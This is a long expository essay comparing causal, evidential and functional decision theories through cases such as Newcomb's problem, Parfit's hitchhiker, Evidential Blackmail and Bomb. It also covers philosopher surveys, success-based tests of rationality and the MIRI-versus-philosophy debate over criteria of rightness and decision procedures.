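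EDT and FDT give the same answer about twins but different answers about Parfit's hitchhiker. In that case, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, paying gains her nothing, but under FDT she should still pay. CDT and EDT imply that she should keep the money, and an agent who knows she will do that can't honestly promise to pay.

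In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000 in the other box on seeing both full. When both are full, CDT and EDT take both, since the agent can see that this yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. FDT takes only box B, because it compares the expected payoffs of the two possible outputs of its decision function when the input is the sight of two full boxes. If the agent would take both boxes on finding box B empty, the expected payoff is $990,010 for the output "take only box B" and $11,000 for "take both".

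Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people think it rational to take both boxes here. They reply that the problem is equivalent to the hitchhiker's. In each case, the agent receives a benefit worth $1 million only if someone predicts that she will then give up $1,000 she could keep. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the vivid image of dying in the desert, or the thought of betraying a rescuer, may explain the difference. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

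The equivalence is a problem for anyone who gives both answers, but it doesn't show which one to change. One could take one transparent box, or decide that paying the driver is a matter of honesty and gratitude and that an entirely selfish agent would have no reason to pay. MIRI's researchers choose the first option, as FDT advises. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Preston Greene's "success-first" approach also recommends it when applied to dispositions to choose.

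Soares and Fallenstein designed their Evidential Blackmail problem to show EDT failing without relying on hidden desires. An AI system that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the system perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends the system a message if there is no scandal and the system will pay, or if there is a scandal and the system won't pay. The message asks for $100 million and explains all this.

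Suppose the message arrives. If the system pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So EDT pays. CDT and FDT refuse, because paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. The tickle defence can't change EDT's answer, because even if the system knows everything about its own desires, the message still links paying with the absence of a scandal.

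A system that always pays loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the rest, an average of $100.2 million. A system that always refuses loses $150 million only when there is a scandal, an average of $0.6 million. An EDT agent choosing between these policies before any message arrived would choose to refuse. A defender of EDT can still accept paying once the message arrives, because everyone who receives it and pays loses less than everyone who receives it and refuses.

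| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT | Disputes about the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | Box B alone | Box B alone | EDT takes both if one adds the tickle defence |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | EDT's answer depends on how closely the twin's move matches |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke | EDT smokes if one adds the tickle defence |
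| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay | A policy chosen before the ride could differ |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Both boxes | Both boxes | Box B alone | CDT and EDT would commit to one box if warned early enough |
| Evidential Blackmail, after the message | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | EDT refuses if it is already certain that it won't pay |

Some of these disputes concern the theories themselves. The last entry in the table assumes that one can't condition on an event of probability zero. Schwarz objects that many philosophers and mathematicians reject this assumption. CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem depends on how one reads "if the agent took one box". Schwarz mentions a "backtracking" reading, on which the predictor would have foreseen the choice and the million would be there, but he considers the ordinary reading much more natural. Every entry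 for FDT assumes that someone has already worked out which facts depend on the agent's decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares do this by drawing a graph for each case, but they have no general method for drawing one.

### What philosophers answer

If one answer to Newcomb's problem had become standard among experts, it might serve as a test even without a proof. In *What do philosophers believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2014) describe a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about the problem. They invited 1,972 faculty members at 99 leading departments, mostly in English-speaking countries and strong in analytic philosophy, and 931 completed the survey. In 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, ran a second survey with a much wider population, inviting 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 completed it.

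| Survey and group | Number | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, faculty in the 99 departments | 931 | 21% | 31% |
| 2020, philosophers who answered the question | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| 2020, decision theorists who answered it | 48 | 21% | 73% |

The 2009 figures come from PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results*. The other 47% chose answers such as "undecided" or "insufficiently familiar with the issue", or skipped the question. Only one of the survey's 30 questions, on the nature of time, left a larger share outside the main options. The 2020 totals come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results* and leave out 714 people who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Leaving them out accounts for much of the apparent rise in both columns. In departments like those of 2009, with answers counted as they were then, the 2020 figures were 20% for one box and 31% for two,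 so opinion had hardly changed in eleven years.

*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, gives the figures for decision theorists. A clear majority of the 48 decision theorists preferred two boxes, and about ten preferred one. In the departments comparable to those of 2009, only 22 decision theorists answered, with 73% for two boxes and 23% for one. The 2009 survey had reached 31. The analysis finds that two-boxing had become more popular among decision theorists since 2009, but in groups this small, a few people changing their minds or their jobs could produce such a shift.

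The survey shows that the question is open within the profession, but it can't easily show which answer is right. Decision theorists may favour two boxes because they have studied the arguments, or because people who find causal reasoning natural are more likely to become decision theorists. Bourget and Chalmers considered whether philosophers' views might be evidence of the truth, as climate scientists' views are about the climate. They declined to claim this because philosophers arguably converge less over time than scientists do.

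*A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* covers all the polls that Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein could find. Professional philosophers tended to prefer two boxes, while other populations split more evenly and tended to prefer one. A test based on majority opinion would therefore depend on whose opinions counted. People who already have a view can also dismiss a majority that disagrees with them. The LessWrong analysis calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" and ranks the fields of philosophy by how far support for two boxes exceeds support for one, with a wider gap counting as worse.

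### Choosing between theories when the data are in dispute

Schwarz thinks FDT gives "insane recommendations" about twins, transparent boxes and blackmail. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and knows this will never happen again. Under FDT, the person should not pay, because blackmailers would probably have left alone the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz finds this irrelevant, since the person is already being blackmailed. Critics have made the same charge with the Bomb case, in which FDT recommends taking a box that visibly contains a bomb. Yet Schwarz says his reaction is not much of an objection. Yudkowsky and Soares would call it irrational to pay, and he writes, "Neither of us can prove that their judgement is right from neutral premises."

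This difficulty affects the whole method. Yudkowsky and Soares argue as if CDT and EDT both had known failures that a better theory should repair. Schwarz replies that he knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a problematic verdict, and he suspects that Ahmed would say the same of EDT. If he is right about Ahmed, each theory gets every case right by the standards of its own defenders. So does FDT, if we accept Yudkowsky and Soares's judgement about the transparent boxes over the common judgement.

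One response is to look for cases so simple that nobody disputes the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a version of the cosmic-ray case in which an agent following EDT takes $1 instead of $100. The agent is almost certain that it would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray struck it, and a strike would mean a $1,000 check-up. Everyone agrees that it should take the $100, but people can still dispute whether EDT recommends the $1, because a defender can ask how a sensible agent became so sure of taking it. An agreed answer is useful as a test only if people also agree on what each theory recommends.

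Cases are still useful for checking whether a person's judgements fit together. Someone who would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes has to find a difference between the two problems or change one of the answers. Someone attracted to EDT has to decide whether to accept its answer in Evidential Blackmail. Such cases can change minds, but people who start from different judgements can each reach a consistent position and still disagree. Consistency can't be the test that MIRI needed, because CDT and EDT can both be applied consistently.

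Schwarz also objects that standard decision theories rest on general arguments as well as intuitions about cases. The best known of these arguments are representation theorems. Such a theorem starts from conditions on preferences that seem reasonable in themselves. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water. The theorem then proves that anyone whose preferences meet all the conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, for some assignment of probabilities and utilities. A critic of the theory has to say which condition is mistaken, so the dispute no longer depends on intuitions about cases involving predictors.

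This kind of argument is better than appealing to one's reaction to a story, but it doesn't settle Newcomb's problem. Joyce, who published a very general representation theorem in 1999, pointed out that CDT and EDT share its conditions. In his view, the two theories agree about how to value prospects but disagree about the perspective from which an agent should assess its acts. The theorem supports multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding the results, but leaves open which hypothetical probabilities to use.

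Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the theorem also covers FDT, since FDT differs from CDT only on the point that Joyce left open. Schwarz doubts this for two reasons. First, Joyce's theorem requires an agent's probabilities to remain coherent when it supposes that it performs an act. An FDT agent supposes something mathematically false about its own decision function while remaining certain of basic arithmetic, which may entail that the supposition is false. Its probabilities would then be incoherent.

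The second reason comes from the blackmail case. Joyce's theorem requires that supposing an act makes the agent certain of performing it. But if FDT recommends refusing to pay, the blackmailer probably never makes a demand, so the agent never gets to refuse. Supposing that FDT recommends an act can therefore make the act less likely. Schwarz regards a representation theorem for FDT as desirable but optional, and his main complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares claim to have one. Even if he is right that Joyce's theorem excludes FDT, it gives no reason to prefer CDT or EDT over the other, because it applies equally to both.

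## Can decision theories be ranked by how well their users do?

People who disagree about which choice is right might still agree about who ends up with more money. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, people who take one box leave with $990,000 on average, and people who take both leave with $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly by making comparisons like this. They say that FDT agents achieve more utility than CDT agents in Newcomb's problem, more than EDT agents in the smoking lesion case, and more than both in Parfit's hitchhiker. This test is attractive because everyone in the dispute already wants agents to get more of what they value.

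### The argument from wealth

The argument is much older than FDT. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis reported that one-boxers taunted two-boxers like him with the question in his title. He answered that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to get the million. By the time they chose, the million was not there, because the predictor had reserved it for people he expected to choose irrationally.

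Lewis then checked whether his opponents had to accept this reply by trying to show that a predictor could enrich irrational people on any view of rationality, including EDT's. Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave the million only for people he expects to make whichever choice EDT counts as irrational. If that choice is taking one box, then taking one box almost certainly comes with a million, so EDT recommends it. If it is taking both, EDT recommends taking both for the same reason. If the choices are tied, he never leaves a million, so taking both is better by $1,000 and they aren't tied. The story contradicts itself in every case, so a follower of EDT can consistently go on treating wealth as a sign of rationality, and a follower of CDT can go on denying it. Lewis regretted this result and called it "a standoff".

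His proof works only if the box is closed. An agent who can see the million in a transparent box already knows it is there, so by EDT's standards the announcement gives her no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. In that version, followers of EDT end up about as poor as followers of CDT. Greene (2018) concludes in *Success-First Decision Theories* that the wealth of one-boxers doesn't vindicate EDT, because EDT's success doesn't generalise.

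The argument is still important. Schwarz notes in *Why ain'cha rich?* that it is the only argument for one-boxing that Ahmed discusses at any length in his book on EDT. Defenders of CDT have also developed Lewis's reply. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow stages a debate in which a two-boxer objects that the comparison is between people who had different opportunities. Most one-boxers had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while most two-boxers had a choice between nothing and $1,000. In either case, taking both boxes gets the larger amount. The two-boxer eventually adopts a new causal theory, on which the sign of rationality is how much wealth a person's choices create in the long run, not how much she ends up with.

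### Acts, plans and theories

Greene thinks the two sides have different experiments in mind. A drug trial varies the treatment and controls for everything else. If an experiment on Newcomb's problem varies the act and holds the contents of box B fixed, taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. If it varies the decision theory that people hold before the prediction, the prediction varies too, and people whose theory recommends taking one box end up nearly $1 million ahead. Greene prefers the second experiment as a measure of rational decision-making. In his view, bad luck or false beliefs may keep a person from her goals, but it would be odd if her rationality did too.

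Three earlier philosophers had built theories on this idea, and Greene finds a problem in each. David Gauthier (1986) held that a disposition to choose is rational if no other disposition would lead one to expect more utility. Roughly, the agent should follow the plan that was best at some earlier time. But Gauthier did not specify which earlier time, and the best plan changes from taking one box before the prediction to taking both afterwards.

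Edward McClennen (1990) fixed the time as the moment when the agent makes a resolution. Someone who first hears of the prediction while standing in front of the boxes has made no resolution, so she takes both. Christopher Meacham (2010) avoided this by having agents follow the strategy they would have chosen from their initial beliefs, before they had any evidence. On a causal reading, the best strategy depends on the probability, given no evidence, that the agent is living before the prediction. With a near-perfect predictor, committing to one box is worthwhile only if that probability is above about 0.001, and it is hard to see what would determine its value.

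Greene suggests that FDT might solve this problem because it doesn't rely on causation and time, but his causal version of the test doesn't always favour FDT. If the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, the agent's decision theory can't have caused the prediction. Greene says that an experiment on such a case would measure the success of whatever produced the agent. FDT still recommends taking one box in this case, as long as the predictor modelled the agent's reasoning. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment.

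### What "utility achieved" measures

Yudkowsky asked two-boxers "why ain'cha rich?" in an earlier essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. In the FDT paper, he and Soares put the argument in terms of parents and children. They say that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were one that parents had to hide from their children for the children's own good.

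The philosopher William MacAskill agreed with the spirit of this criterion. But in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he collected passages from the FDT paper and found that they measure success in several ways, which rank the theories differently.

| Measure | Which theory comes out ahead |
|---|---|
| Utility over the lifetime of an agent that follows the theory | Depends on the world: FDT may win where good predictors are common, but not where people persecute its followers |
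| Average utility if the agent faces a dilemma repeatedly | Depends on the dilemma, and on what stays fixed between repetitions |
| Expected utility | Each theory, by its own way of calculating it |
| Utility in fair problems | Depends on which problems are fair |
| Utility in possible worlds other than the agent's own | Depends on which worlds count |

MacAskill takes lifetime utility to be the main measure, although he thinks it ranks decision procedures, whereas CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts. By this measure, the answer to the question about the daughter depends on the facts. If a long-dead predictor has filled the boxes and the parent doesn't know what is in them, the parent should hope she follows EDT or FDT. If the parent knows what is in them and the daughter doesn't, the parent should hope she follows CDT and collects the extra $1,000. In practice, nobody can do the calculations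 that any of these theories require, so a person with good rules of thumb would do better than someone who tried.

Lifetime success also depends on what agents want. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, suppose each player cares as much about the other's payoff as about her own. Each then values mutual cooperation at 4, mutual defection at 2, and either mixed outcome at 3. Cooperating is now better by 1 whatever the other does, so CDT recommends it. A proud CDT agent who would rather face ruin than give in is also a poor target for blackmail. Schwarz says that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. An agent's lifetime success may therefore reflect its preferences as much as its decision theory.

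Averaging over repetitions depends on assumptions about counterfactuals, even though it seems more objective. In the smoking lesion problem, suppose everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Smokers get the $1,000 pleasure of smoking and a 1% chance of avoiding a fatal cancer, together worth $11,000 on average. People who refrain have a 99% chance of avoiding it, worth $990,000. These averages are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and comparing only the two groups would suggest that people do better by refraining. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent who smokes does best on average. That is correct if people's decision theories have no bearing on who has the lesion, as Greene also assumes when he treats the case as an experiment. Calculating the average therefore requires first deciding what would stay the same if the agent chose differently, which is the question about counterfactuals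 that MIRI wanted answered.

FDT's advantage is easier to accept in a version of the story about Death and the two cities. Death predicts perfectly and will be in whichever city the agent chooses. Fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1,000. An FDT agent stays and saves the money. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent who deliberates in the way Joyce recommends becomes indifferent when it is 50.05% confident that it will stay, and then chooses at random in those proportions. It flees 49.95% of the time, at an average cost of about $500, and dies anyway. It is hard to attribute this loss to worse opportunities, because nobody in the story can survive. But a defender of CDT can still say that an agent who met Death in Aleppo would have lived if it had stayed in Damascus.

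### Which problems are fair?

No decision theory does best in every problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that FDT does. They describe an "alphabetical decision theory" that always picks the action that comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would do very well if a predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else. To exclude such cases, they limit their claim to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They argue that Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor cares only about which boxes the agent will take, and any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box.

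Greene similarly requires that the rewards make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory. If someone poisoned every patient who received a flu drug, the deaths wouldn't show that the drug was worse than a placebo.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't state the restriction exactly. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. The punishment depends only on the action taken, yet the FDT agent always loses, while agents that use other theories may win. Intuitively, the game is unfair to FDT, and one should compare the FDT agent's result with a CDT agent's result in a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of the CDT agent. But Yudkowsky and Soares know of no general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent problem for another.

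Schwarz also asks whether "depends" refers to evidential or subjunctive dependence. If it is evidential, EDT will often do better than FDT. Defenders of CDT may say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better over the long run in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT.

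The boundary between one dilemma and another is also unclear. Yudkowsky and Soares count it as unfair to punish an agent in one problem for its rational behaviour in another, as a mind reader might by paying a million dollars to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But a driver who leaves the hitchhiker in the desert penalises her for what she would do in a city she never reaches. This is fair only if the desert and the city belong to the same problem, and someone who thinks a decision problem begins when the agent has to choose could count them as two.

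The dispute continued on LessWrong in 2025 and 2026. An August 2025 post attributed many critiques of FDT to confusion about Newcomb-like problems. In June 2026, a critic argued that Newcomb's problem is just as unfair as a scheme that pays people for being two-boxers, because both tie the money in a box to how a person decides. The critic added that CDT does best at getting utility causally and EDT does best at getting it evidentially, so it proves little that FDT wins by its own measure. A defender replied that one can always imagine a world that punishes the followers of a given theory, which is why people call such worlds unfair, and that FDT wins in fair problems such as Parfit's hitchhiker. This reply is convincing about worlds that punish people for the theory they hold, but it still needs a definition of fairness that excludes those worlds and includes Parfit's hitchhiker.

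### The box with a bomb in it

MacAskill argues that FDT does badly at getting utility, and his main example is Bomb. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she expected the agent to take Right. She left a note saying that she expected Right, and her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is alone in the universe and will never face another prediction, so its choice can't affect how anyone treats it later.

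One can compare two policies using the agent's probabilities from before it sees the bomb. Let B be the loss, in dollars, from burning to death.

Always take Left: expected loss = 10⁻²⁴ × B

Always take Right: expected loss = $100

Left is the better policy unless B is more than $10²⁶, which is roughly a trillion times the world's yearly economic output. Many people would refuse to put any price on being burned alive, but anyone who drives across town to save $100 accepts a much greater risk of a terrible death than 1 in 10²⁴.

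The result changes if the calculation starts when the agent sees the bomb. Left now means a loss of B and Right a loss of $100, so Right is better for anyone who would pay $100 to avoid burning to death. CDT and EDT both recommend Right, but FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's decision function had returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have done the same and the box would be empty.

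MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each action would yield should choose the action with the highest utility. He considers this a basic constraint on any plausible decision theory, and FDT violates it.

Several commenters on his critique replied that the principle rules out too much. A hitchhiker who has reached the city is also certain of her situation, so Guaranteed Payoffs forbids her to pay the driver. A MIRI employee gave another example, in which a good predictor offers a bet on a fair coin and the agent either wins $2 or loses $1. The predictor pays a winning agent only if she expects that the agent would have paid after losing. An agent who would pay gains 50 cents per bet on average. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse to pay after losing, so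 the predictor never pays that agent, who gains nothing. These examples show that following the principle can leave an agent worse off, but people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem already accept losses of this kind.

FDT recommends accepting a loss for the sake of a policy only when the policy does better on average. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who will cause $1,000,000 of damage unless she receives $1,000, and who tries to target only people who will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses, even after it receives the blackmail letter. If the error rate rises above 0.1%, the agent pays. In both cases, FDT takes into account how likely the agent was to be blackmailed, even though the agent already knows that it has been.

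Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, pointed out that Bomb doesn't specify whether the simulated agent sees a bomb. If it sees no bomb, it takes Left, so the real agent finds a bomb only if the predictor has made a mistake. In that case, Dai says, UDT recommends Right as well. If the simulated agent does see a bomb, the real agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. A selfish agent might reason that its choice doesn't matter if it is the simulation, but that it will burn if it is real and takes Left, so it should take Right. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Dai thinks this could be a problem for a theory meant for humans, who may well have such values, but sees no reason to build an AI that has them.

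### A father who followed FDT

In Bomb, FDT agents do better on average from the prior. Schwarz offers a case called Procreation where he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which they do better. A man is deciding whether to have children, and he knows that having them would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably never have existed, and he values even a miserable existence. So FDT recommends having children. If he followed CDT, he would reason that his decision can't affect whether he was born, so he would have no children and avoid the misery.

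The case depends on the man considering more than his own dispositions when he follows FDT. He assesses a choice by supposing that FDT recommends it to everyone in his position, including his father. An engineer who wanted to give this particular man a good life would have no reason to make him follow FDT, since his father has already decided.

Some commenters thought the case was incoherent. If the father faced exactly the same choice, then so did the grandfather, and so on back to some ancestor whose existence didn't depend on FDT's recommendation. That ancestor would have had no children. Schwarz replied that the man has only some reason to believe his father faced the same choice. Another commenter said the comparison was unfair, because the CDT follower can have a good life while the FDT follower's alternative to misery is no life at all. This objection has some force, because the CDT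 follower benefits from having a father who followed FDT and would probably not have been born if his father had followed CDT. CDT therefore does better if one changes only the man's decision theory, but it may do worse if one changes the whole family's.

### Judging a theory by its prior

Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, thought MacAskill had found a real gap in the FDT paper and that UDT could fill it. For UDT, Demski wrote, getting the most utility means having the highest expected utility according to the agent's own prior. On this standard, Left is the right choice in Bomb. He compared complaining about the agent who meets the bomb to complaining about a bet at trillion-trillion-to-one odds after it has lost. He also proposed that a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in the situation, and that agents should be judged by how they do across everything this process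 could lead to.

The standard has an exact meaning in single-player extensive-form games. Such a game is a tree that shows every chance event, every point where the agent must choose, and what the agent knows at each point. The best policy is the one with the highest average payoff over the whole tree. Game theorists usually also require that a policy remain best from each later stage onwards. Demski describes UDT as dropping this requirement. He adds that these games can't represent an unfair problem, so nobody has to define fairness within them.

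MacAskill had objected that the prior is a poor standard for judging choices. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. He argued that, judged by her prior, she should still choose avocado. Demski replied that this confuses a policy with an act. Even judged by her prior, the best policy is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer, because a policy can assign different choices to different discoveries. The reply works, and it shows that UDT does take account of evidence. UDT can differ from ordinary updating when what the agent would do after one observation affects how likely that observation is, as in Bomb, or what the agent gets after a different observation, as in the bet on the coin.

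UDT passes this test, the clearest version of the utility test, by definition, since it tells agents to choose the policy that is best by their prior. A defender of CDT could instead propose testing for the highest expected causal payoff given what the agent knows now, which CDT would pass by definition. Demski accepts that CDT and EDT are optimal by their own standards. Schwarz prefers to compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them. By that measure, he says, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents, though he admits he can't prove that his test is better.

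Demski also says that his standard doesn't yet cover games with several players. The number game in which a UDT agent predicts that its human opponent will write 9, and so settles for $1, shows why. Soares and Fallenstein took the game from Vladimir Slepnev, who described it in 2011. The human exploits the agent's policy of writing whatever number brings the total to 10. If the agent's policy were to write 9 no matter what, a human who knew this would write 1, and the agent would get $9. But that policy earns nothing against a human who stubbornly writes 9, and the most the agent can get from such a human is $1.

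So no policy is best against both opponents. In a single-player game, the tree fixes what follows from each policy, but in Slepnev's game that depends on how another reasoner would respond to a policy the agent may not have. The agent could have a prior about that response, but the standard doesn't determine what the prior should be. If the prior leads the agent to treat the human's 9 as fixed, then $1 is optimal.

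Logical uncertainty also limits Demski's standard. Suppose the bet depends on whether some distant digit of π is even, rather than on a fair coin. A prior that contains all of mathematics assigns this a probability of 0 or 1, so there is no average to take over the two outcomes. A prior that contains less mathematics might give each outcome a probability of one half, and then paying after losing looks like a good policy. The best policy therefore depends on how much mathematics the prior leaves out. Demski says that the FDT paper concentrated on cases where expected utility according to the prior becomes unclear in this way, so it would have made little sense for the paper to use his standard.

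### Does "winning" give any guidance?

Jesse Clifton and a co-author, both AI safety researchers, argue more generally against choosing principles of rationality by whether they "win". If winning means avoiding dominated strategies, which are certain to leave the agent worse off than some alternative, they argue that an agent can do this with almost any prior, and even without assigning precise probabilities. If it means that results approach the best possible ones in the long run, it is little help with decisions that people can't repeat, such as how to prevent an AI catastrophe. If it means having a good record, that record is useful only if one has reason to expect that whatever produced it will continue.

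The fourth possibility is that a theory wins if it recommends what already seems right. In Evidential Blackmail, the case that Soares and Fallenstein used against EDT, someone may feel strongly that refusing to pay the researcher "wins", and so favour CDT over EDT. Clifton and the co-author discuss this intuition but deny that it objectively measures performance. They think choosing between theories also requires principles that people accept for reasons other than success, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses. They don't think this makes the choice arbitrary, since people can reflect on which principles they find most convincing, as they do in ethics.

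## Were MIRI and academic philosophers answering the same question?

A philosopher can consistently believe that it is rational to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and want to build an AI system that takes only one. CDT supports both views, and several people have suggested that this explains much of the disagreement between MIRI and academic philosophers. If they are right, the two groups were answering different questions, and a test that suits one question might be useless for the other.

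### Judging acts and designing agents

A criterion of rightness is a standard that determines which acts are rational, whatever method the agent uses to choose them. A decision procedure is the method the agent follows. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, illustrates the difference with chess. The winner is whoever checkmates the other player's king, but a player who relied on that definition alone would do worse than one who used rules of thumb, such as keeping her queen back early in the game. Similarly, under act utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, and a person could meet that standard every time without having heard of it. But someone who tried to calculate well-being before every choice might do less good than someone who was honest and kind out of habit.

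Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher with some sympathy for CDT, applied this distinction to decision theory in a 2019 online exchange with Rob Bensinger of MIRI. He used "R_CDT" for the claim that an act is rational only if it can be expected to cause the largest increase in value, and "P_CDT" for the procedure of taking only acts that are rational under R_CDT. Garfinkel thought that philosophers who discuss "CDT" usually mean R_CDT, while people in AI safety usually mean P_CDT.

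Someone who believes R_CDT can refuse to build an agent that runs P_CDT, because building an agent is an act with consequences. Suppose an engineer is designing a system that will face Newcomb's problem, and the predictor will examine the finished system before filling the boxes. The design causally affects the prediction, so a system that takes only box B will earn far more on average than one that takes both. R_CDT therefore implies both that the engineer should build the system that takes one box and that this system will act irrationally when it leaves the $1,000 behind.

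If the predictor filled the boxes before the engineer started work, the design can't affect their contents, so by R_CDT the engineer should build a system that takes both. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar point about timing in the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies. A programmer who can alter one of the programs after the copying should make it defect, but a programmer writing the algorithm that both will run should not have it follow CDT.

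### Did the two sides disagree?

The FDT paper mostly compares decision procedures, whereas CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts. MacAskill therefore concluded that FDT was "not playing the same game" and that it was odd to present the three as rivals. He also thought the best procedure to code into an AI would be far messier than any of them and would depend on the world and the system's computing power.

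Garfinkel agreed that there were two questions and thought that AI safety researchers could mostly ignore the philosophers' one. To show why, he stated a rival criterion, R_UDT, under which an act is rational only if it would have been chosen by the procedure that would produce the most expected value if an agent followed it for life. R_CDT and R_UDT differ on whether it is rational to take one transparent box or two, but under both it seems rational to build systems that take one. He later became less sure that the two criteria would always lead to the same design, especially when agents might cooperate without any causal contact.

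Bensinger replied that MIRI was looking for a criterion of rightness. It wrote down algorithms because they help show what a criterion implies, and philosophers sometimes do the same. For example, Joyce and Frank Arntzenius proposed step-by-step methods of deliberation for the story about Death and the two cities, where CDT's advice is otherwise unclear. Bensinger said that the word "functional" in FDT's name reflects a focus on what an agent's decisions achieve, however the agent computes them. He also saw no reason to judge a machine's decisions by a different standard, since the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. The theories also give people conflicting advice. If human minds could be copied in software, followers of CDT and UDT would treat their own copies differently.

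MIRI's writings support Bensinger's account of the question MIRI meant to ask. Garfinkel himself pointed out that the FDT paper's abstract refers to normative principles, which encourages philosophers to read the theory as a criterion. In *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, Yudkowsky likewise presents "logical decision theory", the family that includes FDT, as the principle of rational choice, and denies that it is merely a useful kind of irrationality.

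Yudkowsky opens with the question of whether it is rational for ordinary people to vote. If a candidate loses by 50,833 votes to 50,220, one more vote would have changed nothing, so CDT gives her supporters little reason to turn out. If she wins by 8,001 to 8,000, each of her 8,001 voters can think she swung the election, but if she wins by 8,003 to 8,000, none of them can. Yudkowsky finds this odd, and he classes voting as a Newcomb-like problem because other voters may reason in similar ways. This is an argument about how citizens should vote, not about software design. MacAskill's complaint still has some force, though, because MIRI's main evidence concerned how well agents do, and a defender of R_CDT can accept all of it and keep her view of which acts are rational.

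Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks much of the disagreement is about words. In the interview transcribed in *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, he separates two disputes that people often conflate. The first is whether to reason causally or evidentially, and he sees uncertainty about this among both philosophers and AI researchers. The second is about updatelessness, or whether to follow the policy that looked best before one's observations. On this one, he thinks the two communities are interested in different questions and use the word "right" differently. He says causal decision theorists wouldn't recommend building an AI that uses causal decision theory, because that would have bad consequences.

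Christiano also mentions one possible disagreement about facts. A hitchhiker who has reached the city and is about to withdraw the $1,000 might wonder whether she is really there or exists only in the driver's prediction of what she would do. If she takes the second possibility seriously, paying looks more attractive.

There is little evidence about what causal decision theorists would build. When a MIRI employee suggested that Christiano was being too charitable to them, Garfinkel replied that he was sympathetic to causal decision theory but opposed building systems that consistently follow it. He knew at least a few other people who held both views, but admitted that this was a small sample.

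### Global CDT and "commitment theory"

MacAskill thinks philosophers can answer both questions with one theory. He suggests using expected utility to evaluate anything that can be better or worse, including acts, rules and characters. The causal version is Global CDT. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a follower of Global CDT can say that defecting is the right act but that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. The second claim holds if, for instance, other people can tell what sort of person one is, or if past cooperation leads to future opportunities. MacAskill doesn't call this "rational irrationality", because the disposition is rational and the resulting act is irrational, so no single thing is both.

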